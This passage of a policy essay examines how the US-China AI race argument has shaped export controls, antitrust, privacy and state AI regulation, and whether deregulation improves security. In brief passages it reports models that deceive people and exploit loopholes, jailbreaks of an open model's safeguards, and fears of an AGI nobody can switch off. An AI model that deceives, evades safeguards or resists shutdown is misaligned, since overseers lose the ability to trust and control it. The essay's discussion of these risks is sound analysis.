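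Aschenbrenner clearly gained a career from the essay, and a young former OpenAI researcher probably wouldn't have raised so much money so quickly without it. But the part about China may not have made the difference. Investors needed to believe that AI companies would buy enormous amounts of computing power and electricity, and competition between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would be enough to cause that without a foreign rival. Transformer calls the race narrative his "lucrative investment thesis", but the thesis seems to be mostly about how much AI will grow.

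The fund is weak evidence about what he intended. Someone who sincerely expects a huge expansion of data centres would buy shares in the companies that supply them, and so would someone who wrote the essay to push up the price of those shares. The order of events doesn't show which he was, because both would publish first and raise money afterwards. However, the fund means he now loses money if governments decide to slow AI down, which is a good reason to check his later arguments more carefully.

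Aschenbrenner's influence on policy is also easy to exaggerate. A few months after his essay appeared, the congressional US-China commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. The timing is consistent with his having influenced the commission, but doesn't prove it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the US might run such a programme, credits him with bringing the idea into the mainstream but adds that people in Silicon Valley had been discussing it for years. He seems to have made a familiar idea respectable, or at least better known, when officials were looking for one.

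### The foundation behind the chip controls

The export controls of October 2022 did more than any speech to turn the race into policy, and profit alone doesn't explain their origins. According to a WIRED report cited by Transformer, the key work can be traced to several people who overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, and at the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had researched threats to human survival at Oxford and worked on Schmidt's commission, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers.

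Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, helped pay for much of this network, including CSET and RAND, an older and larger think tank. It also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation focuses on global catastrophes, including those that AI might cause. The people around it were alarmed by how fast AI was improving, and some already held the beliefs about AGI that spread through the Biden administration after ChatGPT.

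The controls also cost American companies money. Nvidia called them "misguided", and a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed making them stricter. But according to Phenomenal World, most people thought for some years that keeping chips from China was compatible with American business, and as late as March 2025 no major technology company had asked the government to allow sales of the best chips to China. The conflict became open that summer, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Trump to allow some sales. *Great Power Antinomies* describes a split between China hawks, who believe in a great struggle between democracy and authoritarianism, and business leaders, who want to sell abroad. Both groups say they want to win the race, but at least one of them must be arguing for a chip policy that works against that goal.

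A critic can still point to vested interests in the network. Open Philanthropy, whose founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025, once gave OpenAI $30 million. Chhabra now runs national security policy at Anthropic, according to Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Anthropic supports tight export controls, which benefit the company if they hold back its Chinese competitors.

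Most of these connections are coincidences in time. Chhabra moved to Anthropic after his time in government, and the controls came a month before ChatGPT, when few people could have predicted how much money a company like Anthropic would make. In at least one case, the company took ideas from the think tank, as Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credited his "entente strategy" to a RAND draft. Officials may still have hoped for good jobs later, but nobody has produced evidence that they did.

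What officials told reporters on background suggests that their concern about China was sincere. Axios found that every background conversation with senior Biden officials "came back to China", whatever the administration was saying in public. If officials were using China as an excuse, they might have been expected to talk about something else in these conversations. This isn't conclusive, since officials know that reporters will use what they hear, but it is better evidence than a speech.

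Sincere people can still have too much influence. If one foundation funds both the researchers and the congressional fellows who read their work, officials may hear the same assumption from several people and mistake it for independent agreement. That seems a more serious criticism of the network than the charge that its members profit. It applies to the critics too. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, and it also funds the centre where the journalist who wrote the article is in residence. The article still criticises the foundation's own network, which suggests that funding doesn't fully determine what people write.

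The network also overlaps with Schmidt's, and its members don't all agree. In December 2024 Schmidt and Matheny published *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* with the historian Philip Zelikow and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. They argued that the US had to work hard with its allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in the most advanced AI (Zelikow et al., 2024). Cuéllar has also written with Matt Sheehan that the question officials in Washington ask them most often is who is winning the race between the US and China. They answered, "Artificial intelligence is winning".

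## How has the race argument been used against regulation and local accountability?

Companies and officials have cited competition with China when opposing privacy rules, antitrust bills, safety tests and local bans on data centres. They usually argue that a rule would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the belief behind this argument the Regulation Sacrifice. People mostly made the argument in public, so its use is easy to show, but its effect on decisions is harder to show. Most bills in Congress fail anyway, and politicians who already dislike a rule can cite China as an additional reason to oppose it.

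### Zuckerberg in the Senate

At a Senate hearing on 10 April 2018, Orrin Hatch asked Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg what changes in the law could prevent a repeat of the Cambridge Analytica case, in which a research firm that had worked with Trump's campaign harvested information from 87 million users. Zuckerberg said, in part, that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but that Americans still had to be able to innovate there, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" (Quartz, *Zuckerberg's talking points*).

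The AI Now Institute later wrote that Zuckerberg had blamed consent requirements for this risk. That isn't quite right, because he accepted special consent in the same answer and was using China to argue for mild privacy rules. He also told Senator Lindsey Graham that he would welcome regulation "if it's the right regulation", according to the transcript in CNN's *Lawmakers Grill Facebook CEO On Massive Data Scandal* (2018).

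Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing, captured by an Associated Press photographer, were blunter. If senators asked about breaking up Facebook, he was to reply that this "strengthens Chinese companies". Critics of the race narrative rarely have private documents, and these notes show that Facebook had prepared the China argument as a defence against being broken up. They don't show that Zuckerberg disbelieved the argument, though he had spent years courting Beijing in the hope of bringing Facebook to China.

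Congress passed no general privacy law afterwards, but there are explanations other than the China argument. Dylan Byers, a CNN reporter, said that afternoon that the senators' questions were "all over the map" and that they didn't understand the technology. The Federal Trade Commission sued to break up Facebook in 2020 despite the China argument. The commission lost in 2025, when a judge found that the company had enough competition for American users, partly from the Chinese-owned app TikTok.

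### Antitrust and privacy bills

AI Now's 2023 critique describes how this talking point became an organised campaign. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said that people worried about the power of American technology companies should remember that Chinese ones "are not going to be broken up". In September 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper on the national security risks of four antitrust bills:

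- The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would make it harder for companies to resist malicious activity.
- The ACCESS Act would make them share data and connect their services with other organisations, including foreign ones.
- The Platform Competition and Opportunity Act would restrict mergers by American companies but not by their foreign rivals.
- The Ending Platform Monopolies Act would also put American companies at a disadvantage by limiting mergers.

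The complaint about data is specific, and Congress could have dealt with it by excluding foreign companies from the sharing. The complaints about mergers depend on the assumption that the US gets stronger when its biggest companies buy smaller ones, which supporters of the bills denied.

Twelve former senior security officials then made similar arguments in a letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. Those ties are a good reason to check what the officials wrote, but they don't make them wrong about data.

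None of the four bills became law. The first got furthest. A Senate committee approved it 16 to 6 in January 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it. The security argument evidently didn't persuade those sixteen senators. It may have made party leaders less keen to hold a vote, but the companies were also telling the public that the bill would ruin popular services, and it is hard to say which argument had more effect.

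Joe Biden had already answered this kind of lobbying in his July 2021 order on competition, which said that the US should respond to foreign monopolies with more competition at home, not by tolerating its own monopolies. AI Now calls this a "clear refutation", but it is a rival theory of what makes a country strong, and the order didn't test it. Sandberg's claim about China soon looked weaker, though, because Beijing became much tougher on Alibaba and Tencent, although some scholars think it was mainly reasserting control over them.

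The US Chamber of Commerce also used the race argument against privacy legislation. In September 2022 one of its vice presidents warned that the American Data Privacy and Protection Act could hurt American companies in "a global race with China to lead the world in AI". A House committee had approved the bill 53 to 2, but it then stalled. The best-known obstacle, which had nothing to do with China, was that the bill would have overridden parts of California's own privacy law. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a Californian, objected to this. AI Now adds that China had been passing its own data protection laws, however well it enforced them, so it was not the regulatory vacuum that lobbyists described.

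AI Now thinks the race argument has been most effective at winning government support for AI. Schmidt's commission had called the concentration of the AI industry a threat to American competitiveness. One response was a plan to give researchers across the country access to public computing resources. But AI Now expected the government to rent the computers from the few companies that dominate the industry, which would bring them more business.

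### Who brought up China in the Senate hearings on AI?

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recordings. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages from the hearings by theme. She found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators often shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests, which she calls "AI nationalism".

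William Dally of Nvidia told senators to balance concerns about security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area". Rijul Gupta, the head of Deep Media, warned them not to copy China's "state-driven approach" to regulation. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and asked how the US could promote AI that strengthens democracy. Senator Amy Klobuchar spoke of an "American way of putting things in place".

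In 2018 Zuckerberg warned that China had too few rules, whereas in 2024 Gupta used it as an example of having too many. Either description can support lighter regulation in the US, which is a reason to be a bit suspicious of both.

According to Leach, senators took up AI nationalism after industry witnesses had laid it out, but her quotations don't show this. In her examples, Senator Coons brought up China at the first hearing, before the companies did. Gupta testified at the fifth, and Leach's list of witnesses puts Dally at the third, although she labels his remark as coming from the first. The two industry witnesses she quotes from the first hearing, Sam Altman and Christina Montgomery of IBM, talk about protecting innovation in those passages and don't mention China. Senator Cory Booker also said the genie was out of the bottle two hearings before Dally did.

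Leach also describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. She classifies eight of the 21 witnesses as purely from the industry, or 13 if former employees and academics with industry ties are included. One of the 13 is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so industry ties didn't guarantee support for racing.

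The study is good evidence that people made this argument to senators and that some senators agreed with it. But Leach offers representative quotations instead of counts, so it's unclear how common the argument was. Despite the argument, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed licences for developers of the most powerful models in September 2023, though Congress never passed their plan.

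### California's safety bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

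Newsom vetoed the bill, as its opponents wanted, but gave reasons other than the race with China. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether they were being used in risky settings, so it could give the public a false sense of security. A veto message doesn't record everything a governor considered, and Newsom also had to take into account companies in his state that strongly opposed the bill. But that concern was about California's economy, and he would have had it even if China had no AI industry. A year later he signed a milder law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

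### Fifty sets of rules

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz said that conflicting state rules would handicap the US against China. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, made the same argument that year, warning that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

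The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. The opposition was smaller than that count suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had clearly lost. The race argument failed because senators cared more about other things. Many Republicans who are as worried about China as Cruz is still opposed the ban. Republican governors wanted to keep their powers, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians.

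Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 intended to limit state regulation. He called AI a strategic priority and said that companies needed one central source of approval. In *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order*, Hendrix (2025) discussed the order with the law professor Olivier Sylvain, who had predicted that it would fail as soon as it reached court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump could pressure states but couldn't give the companies what they had failed to get from the Senate.

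Conflicting state laws impose real costs, regardless of competition with China. A company that offers one model across the country may have to work with several definitions of a risky system, run different tests and keep different records. This is hardest on small companies, which can't spread the legal fees over millions of customers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, estimated in 2022 that if every state passed its own privacy law, businesses would pay more than $1 trillion over ten years to comply with laws from outside their home states. That estimate is probably high, since it assumes fifty broad laws.

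These costs are a good argument for a single federal standard, but the ten-year ban would have stopped states from enforcing their laws without putting a federal law in their place. Paperwork also probably wouldn't decide the contest with China. The companies closest to their Chinese rivals spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so the cost of extra forms hardly matters to them. A state law that delayed a model's release by months would matter more, so it makes sense to judge these laws one at a time. Sacks's figure of 1,200 state AI laws doesn't help with that, because counts of this size include bills that legislators have only proposed, and most of those never pass.

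### OpenAI's requests

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration its suggestions for the AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. The company wanted faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, and fewer copyright restrictions on training data, all of which it presented as ways to beat China.

Some of these requests are more closely connected to the race than others. Computing power clearly affects how good a country's models are. American companies are also at a disadvantage if they have to pay for books and articles that Chinese companies use for free. But this doesn't settle who should pay. Congress could decide that beating China is worth the money and pay the authors itself. If the disadvantage alone were enough to excuse American companies from paying, it would excuse them from any expense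 that a Chinese competitor avoids.

The July Action Plan promised to remove regulatory barriers, speed up infrastructure projects, discourage state AI rules and buy more AI, much as OpenAI had hoped. It did nothing about copyright, although Trump said at the launch that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article and that China wasn't doing so. OpenAI may have influenced the details, but the administration was already moving in this direction.

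Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI two months before OpenAI wrote. David Sacks said afterwards that DeepSeek's R1 model showed that Trump was "right to rescind" it, because the order had hamstrung American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. But R1 came out on the day of the revocation, which Trump had promised long before, so the model can't have caused the decision, though it gave Sacks a better justification for it.

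### The order that Trump postponed and then signed

In the spring of 2026, the race argument seemed to stop a federal policy within a day. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had become so good at finding software security flaws that in April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting with Wall Street chief executives. The White House then drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity that would let companies voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release.

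*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony the next afternoon for the signing of an AI executive order. Trump called it off hours before it was due to start. The Associated Press report *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) confirms his stated reason, which was that the US was ahead of China and everyone else and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". He also said he thought the order "could have been a blocker", according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

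People familiar with the decision gave reporters other reasons. Some of Nextgov's sources said several chief executives couldn't attend. In Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), one source says the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation" and that Sacks hated the order too. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had spoken to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor was told that they persuaded the White House to stop the order, while OpenAI supported it.

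Other objections were practical. One industry source asked why the Treasury would have a leading role in finding security flaws, which is normally the work of other agencies. Another question was whether giving the US government 90 days of access would prevent companies from showing a model to allied governments that wanted to test it themselves.

These explanations overlap. Musk or Zuckerberg may have talked to Trump about China, and Trump may dislike regulation partly because he thinks it helps China. But we can't tell from his public statement alone that concern about China changed his mind.

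What happened next suggests that the objection wasn't firm. On 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed an order that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes as nearly identical to the draft. The lobbying firm BGR (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, found two notable differences. The signed version adds the commerce secretary to the officials who must be consulted and cuts the maximum access period from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, so they got almost 80% of the reduction they asked for.

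The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the National Security Agency decide which models are powerful enough to be covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. The order says this part does not authorise mandatory licensing. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) still calls it a fundamental change from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. "Fundamental" is too strong for a voluntary scheme, but Trump did sign most of what he had said might lose the US its lead.

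The US position relative to China can't have changed much in twelve days. If Trump really objected because of China, a shorter review was enough to satisfy him. The objections, including the race argument, probably delayed and weakened the order, but they didn't defeat it.

The race argument can also support oversight. A government that wants to beat China has good reason to find out whether a new model could break into American banks. The order promises both better cybersecurity and "global AI dominance". Two days before the planned ceremony, Vice President JD Vance said that Trump wanted to "win the AI race against all other countries in the world" and that the administration also wanted to protect people.

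### Selling the race to voters

Some companies have also taken the argument to the public. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two super PACs, one to shape AI policy in California. The American Edge Project ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China.

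Spending this much shows that the companies care who wins, but not that their message persuades voters. A candidate with $100 million behind him might win because voters saw his name so often. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, notes that much of Trump's own movement favours regulating AI, even though Trump talks about the race constantly.

One early experiment also suggests that such messages have limited effect. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Some read that the US should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read about the risk of war or humanity's common interests, and some read no article. The articles did little to change people's views on military AI spending or on cooperating with China. But everyone had first read that experts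 thought an AI arms race was beginning, so Zhang and Dafoe couldn't compare people who had heard about a race with people who hadn't. They also didn't ask about safety rules, and most voters had not yet used a chatbot. The experiment therefore leaves open whether race talk makes people less willing to regulate AI.

### Data centres

The race argument enters local politics through data centres. A town council considering one has to think about water, farmland, noise and electricity bills, while the developer can say that the country needs the computing power to beat China. Food & Water Watch, a campaign group that wants a nationwide pause on new data centres, argues in *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026) that this silences debate, because companies can dismiss every environmental review and every question from residents as "helping China".

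The group also says that only the pursuit of AGI requires the largest data centres, and that Americans are suffering "so Silicon Valley can race itself". If that is true, companies would want those data centres even if nobody cited competition with China.

The group doesn't describe a case in which officials overrode residents' objections to a data centre because of China. Its own figures suggest that residents often win. It says that by July 2026 opponents had defeated more than $130 billion of proposed projects that year, and New York had introduced a one-year pause. Superville and Tang report that Trump kept supporting data centres in an election year while politicians from both parties were distancing themselves from them. He seems much more persuaded by the race argument than people who would have to live near a data centre are.

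A serious reply to local objections is that each town has a reason to refuse a data centre even when the country would be better off if one accepted. If more computing power makes the whole country safer, everyone benefits, but only the host town gets the pylons and higher bills. Governments face the same problem with airports and military bases. This is a reason to compensate the town properly or to choose a site with plentiful water, but it doesn't justify skipping the environmental review. A national need for data centres also doesn't establish that a particular valley is the right place for one.

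Some supporters of data centres have linked their opponents to Beijing. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, said that Chinese propaganda was "running a co-ordinated push" to persuade Americans to stop building them. Food & Water Watch says the investor Kevin O'Leary claimed without evidence that China was funding its movement, and that Fox News had to retract its coverage of his claims. Chinese propagandists may well enjoy encouraging these protests, but a farmer can worry about his water supply without their help, and whether his complaint is justified doesn't depend on who else repeats it.

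## Does giving up regulation make a country faster or safer?

Companies that want lighter rules often say that the country's security depends on them. Critics usually reply that there is no race, or that the companies are acting out of self-interest. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) instead grants that AI matters to national security but argues that deregulation would not make a country more secure. On his view, even a committed China hawk should want AI rules.

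Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, defines the Regulation Sacrifice strictly. It holds that each month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from near-term oversight, so a government should win first and tidy up later. In his view this makes sense only if three assumptions are all true:

- Durable lead: a burst of speed gives a country a lead that its rivals can't quickly erase.
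- Low drag: rules such as licensing and compulsory testing slow developers down enough to matter.
- Net security benefit: getting ahead makes the country safer by more than hurried, lightly supervised deployment makes it less safe.

Few politicians would accept the doctrine in this form. Ted Cruz can oppose a particular licensing rule without believing that gaining a month outweighs every possible safeguard. But anyone who says that a rule would make the US lose the race relies on milder versions of the same assumptions.

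### How long does a lead last?

Abiri's main evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In January 2024 the best American model scored 9.3% higher than the best Chinese one. By February 2025 the difference was 1.7%, although the US had about ten times as much computing power for AI and nearly twelve times as much private investment.

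These percentages are hard to interpret because Arena scores work like chess ratings and have no natural zero. At the scores of the time, roughly 1,150 to 1,400 points, a 9.3% lead meant that users preferred the American model in about 65% of votes, and a 1.7% lead meant about 53%. The gap did narrow, but votes on chat answers are weak evidence of whether a model can hack into a bank. Abiri also cites MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. By then the best models were close to full marks, so their scores had little room to differ.

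Newer estimates measure the gap in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked at models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, anyone can download. He found that, as of 3 December 2026, a publicly available closed model had first matched the score of the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days earlier. The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months before.

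Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones evidently depend a great deal on the tasks tested. Epoch AI found an average gap of only four months in general ability during 2026, which might suggest that Chinese models lag less in general work than in hacking. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found the reverse for an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. Overall, it matched an American model from the previous December, a gap of six months, while in cybersecurity it matched one from February, a gap of four months. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put the same model four months behind on narrow hacking tasks and seven months behind on long ones.

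The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that used 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train their models on public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth.

The size of the gap also depends on when one starts and stops counting. Raschka's gap was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and grew by a day every day after that because no better open model appeared. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that customers could use the model online from 23 October, and stopping the count there gives 52 days. But Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. His figures also don't strictly compare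 two countries, since the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was itself about six months behind the closed ones.

All these estimates are under a year, so Abiri is right that nobody has built a long lead in AI models. But a short lead can last if the leader releases something new each time its rival catches up. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" for this reason. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. In hacking, the gap had "broadly held" since July, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The lead still remained almost two years after it fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months, a drop that suggested it was about to vanish.

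### Do rules slow developers down?

Abiri calls environmental regulation perhaps the strongest evidence against a trade-off between rules and innovation. He relies on the Porter hypothesis, the idea that well-designed environmental standards prompt enough innovation to more than repay the cost of complying. He says a review of 58 studies confirms that such rules consistently drive innovation. He also credits Tesla's rise to California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles.

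He is more cautious in his footnotes than in his text. He describes one review he cites as finding that regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage innovation in cleaner technologies. That is a good answer to people who predict ruin, but it doesn't show that regulation speeds an industry up. Pollution rules lead companies to invent ways of polluting less. Comparable rules for AI would lead them to invent better tests and safeguards, which would be very welcome but wouldn't necessarily produce a more capable model sooner.

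The timescales also differ. California adopted its rule in 1990, Tesla was founded in 2003, and the company took years more to sell cars in large numbers. A government worried about a three-month lead can't wait that long for a rule to bring benefits. California could also impose its rule on any large carmaker selling there, including foreign ones, whereas Americans can download a Chinese model without anyone's approval.

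Abiri's examples from finance and medicine mostly compare one kind of regulation with another. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox", in which companies try out new products under supervision, and authorisation took 40% less time there than through the regulator's usual process. In the US, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let the regulator charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. So governments can make regulation much quicker, but even a ten-month review would be more than three times as long as the gap that Raschka measured.

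There is less evidence about AI itself. IBM reported that adopting standards for recording where data came from cut by 58% the time it took to clear outside data for use, but those standards were voluntary, and IBM sells AI governance software. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main thing that would help a market grow, but that market was digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. His case is stronger when he cites the law professor Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's weakness in technology mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. If she is right, repealing Europe's privacy law would do little to close the gap.

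Abiri concedes that bad rules can be expensive. Dodd-Frank, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. Rules can also cause delays. Since 2023 China has required security assessments before companies offer generative AI to the public, and Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot waited about six months for approval. Abiri uses this example to show that Chinese developers face regulation too, but it also shows that a rule can delay a leading product for twice as long as Raschka's gap. He says most later models got approval within weeks, once the paperwork was standard, so the same rule may cause long delays at first and much shorter ones afterwards.

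A rule can delay a company's releases without delaying its research. Suppose a company has to wait 30 days for a review, the maximum under the voluntary scheme that Trump signed in June 2026. Its engineers can keep training the next model in the meantime. Each release comes a month late, but the delays don't add up, so after twelve releases the company is still only one month behind. A rule that stopped all training until the reviewers had finished would delay the company far more. The low-drag assumption is therefore true of some rules and false of others, and a politician who invokes the race should be able to say how many months of delay a particular rule would cause.

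### Does a hurried lead make a country safer?

Abiri tests the security benefit over three periods from Dario Amodei's 2023 testimony to the Senate. For the next year or so, he concentrates on disinformation. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed share prices down. He discusses three remedies: labels that record where a picture came from, requirements that platforms disclose how they choose what to show people, and legal liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. Companies have voluntarily promised labels but been slow to introduce them, so he wants legislation.

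Russian propagandists won't label their own fakes, which limits what labels can do, but labels could help people confirm that a picture is genuine. Abiri's case is still strong here because most of these duties fall on social media platforms, so scrapping them would expose the country to more risk and hardly speed up AI research.

He says much of this also applies to cybersecurity, and events in 2026 provided a better test than any he had. Defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which began in April, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which could also build complete attacks on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They wrote for Anthropic, a competitor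 of GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but Epoch AI's results also look worrying. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. After a wave of serious vulnerabilities came to light, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had begun to materialise by late October.

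That short lead came from speed, but it helped defenders only because Anthropic held the model back. If the company had sold it to everyone in April, attackers would have had it on the same day as the people fixing the software. Anthropic held it back voluntarily, and a law could require every American developer to do so. No American law could have made Zhipu do the same, though, and the White House's voluntary reviews don't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

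For the medium term, one to three years, Abiri worries most about biological weapons. Amodei had warned the Senate that AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a sophisticated biological attack. The proposed remedies include testing models before release and screening orders at companies that make DNA. Abiri mentions DNA screening only briefly, but it may be his best example, because it works whichever country built the model and doesn't delay AI developers. Testing models is harder to defend on these grounds, because American tests do nothing about Chinese models that anyone can download. CAISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models it was compared with.

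In the long term he fears that a government in a hurry will hand military or intelligence work to an AGI that doesn't do what people intended and that nobody can switch off. He takes on three arguments for racing to AGI anyway:

- Democracies must get there first so that AGI reflects their values. Abiri answers that rivals will steal or copy whatever democracies build. He gets his example wrong, since he says that the weights of Meta's Llama 3 leaked, while the source he cites describes a leak of the original LLaMA in 2023. But theft is a real danger, and the obvious response is compulsory security at the laboratories. That is a kind of regulation, and Aschenbrenner wants tight security too.
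- Safety researchers need the most advanced systems to study. Abiri answers that they already have full access to models that deceive people and exploit loopholes, and still struggle to fix them. He points to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists who had paused some genetic engineering agreed on safety rules and then carried on. The precedent shows that research can flourish under rules, but those biologists weren't worried that a rival who ignored the rules would dominate the world.
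- A leader's advantages build on each other, while its safety discoveries help everyone. Abiri answers with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he says stigmatised offensive programmes and left defensive research alone. That treaty binds nearly every country, so it says little about a country that regulates alone. And a chemical weapon doesn't help anyone to invent a better one, which is exactly what people expect AGI to do.

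### When a few months might be enough

If AI systems took over most AI research and made it ten times faster, a country three months behind would be missing what used to be 30 months of progress. It might match the leader's current model three months later, but the leader would have made another 30 months' worth of progress by then. Abiri's figures for the gap end in early 2025, when people still did most of the research, so they can't rule this out. He partly accepts the point when he writes of the "potentially irreversible advantage" of deploying AGI weapons first. If that advantage exists, the durable-lead assumption holds in the case that matters most. Faster research would also make mistakes more dangerous, because the systems would be more powerful and people would have less time to notice problems.

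Another objection uses Abiri's own evidence that Chinese companies match American models within months. If they do, American safety rules can't protect anyone from Chinese models, and the government might do better to slow the technology's spread with export controls. Abiri thinks the controls have had little lasting effect, since Chinese developers narrowed the gap anyway and learned to manage with fewer chips. But the gap might have been even smaller without the controls, which are probably one reason, along with money, that China has so much less computing power than the US. Abiri also favours stronger export controls when he writes about biological weapons. A government can have both export controls and safety rules, as Amodei proposes. Export controls are meant to hold back a rival's models, but an American model that goes wrong is dangerous however far behind China is.

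Whether giving up regulation makes a country safer depends heavily on the months of lead gained and the risk added, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a country requires safety tests, and dropping them would lengthen its lead by two months. Each extra month cuts half a percentage point from the chance that a rival inflicts a disaster on it. Skipping the tests adds two points to the chance that one of its own models causes an equally bad disaster. Dropping them therefore raises the total risk by one point. In the other three rows, which change the assumptions, faster research means that each month of lead cuts the risk from a rival by two points.

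| Case | Months gained | Risk removed per month | Risk added | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research | 2 | 0.5 points | 2 points | Up 1 point |
| Faster research | 2 | 2 points | 2 points | Down 2 points |
| Faster research, but the tests take only a week | 0.25 | 2 points | 2 points | Up 1.5 points |
| Faster research, but the rival drops its tests too | 0 | 2 points | 4 points | Up 4 points |

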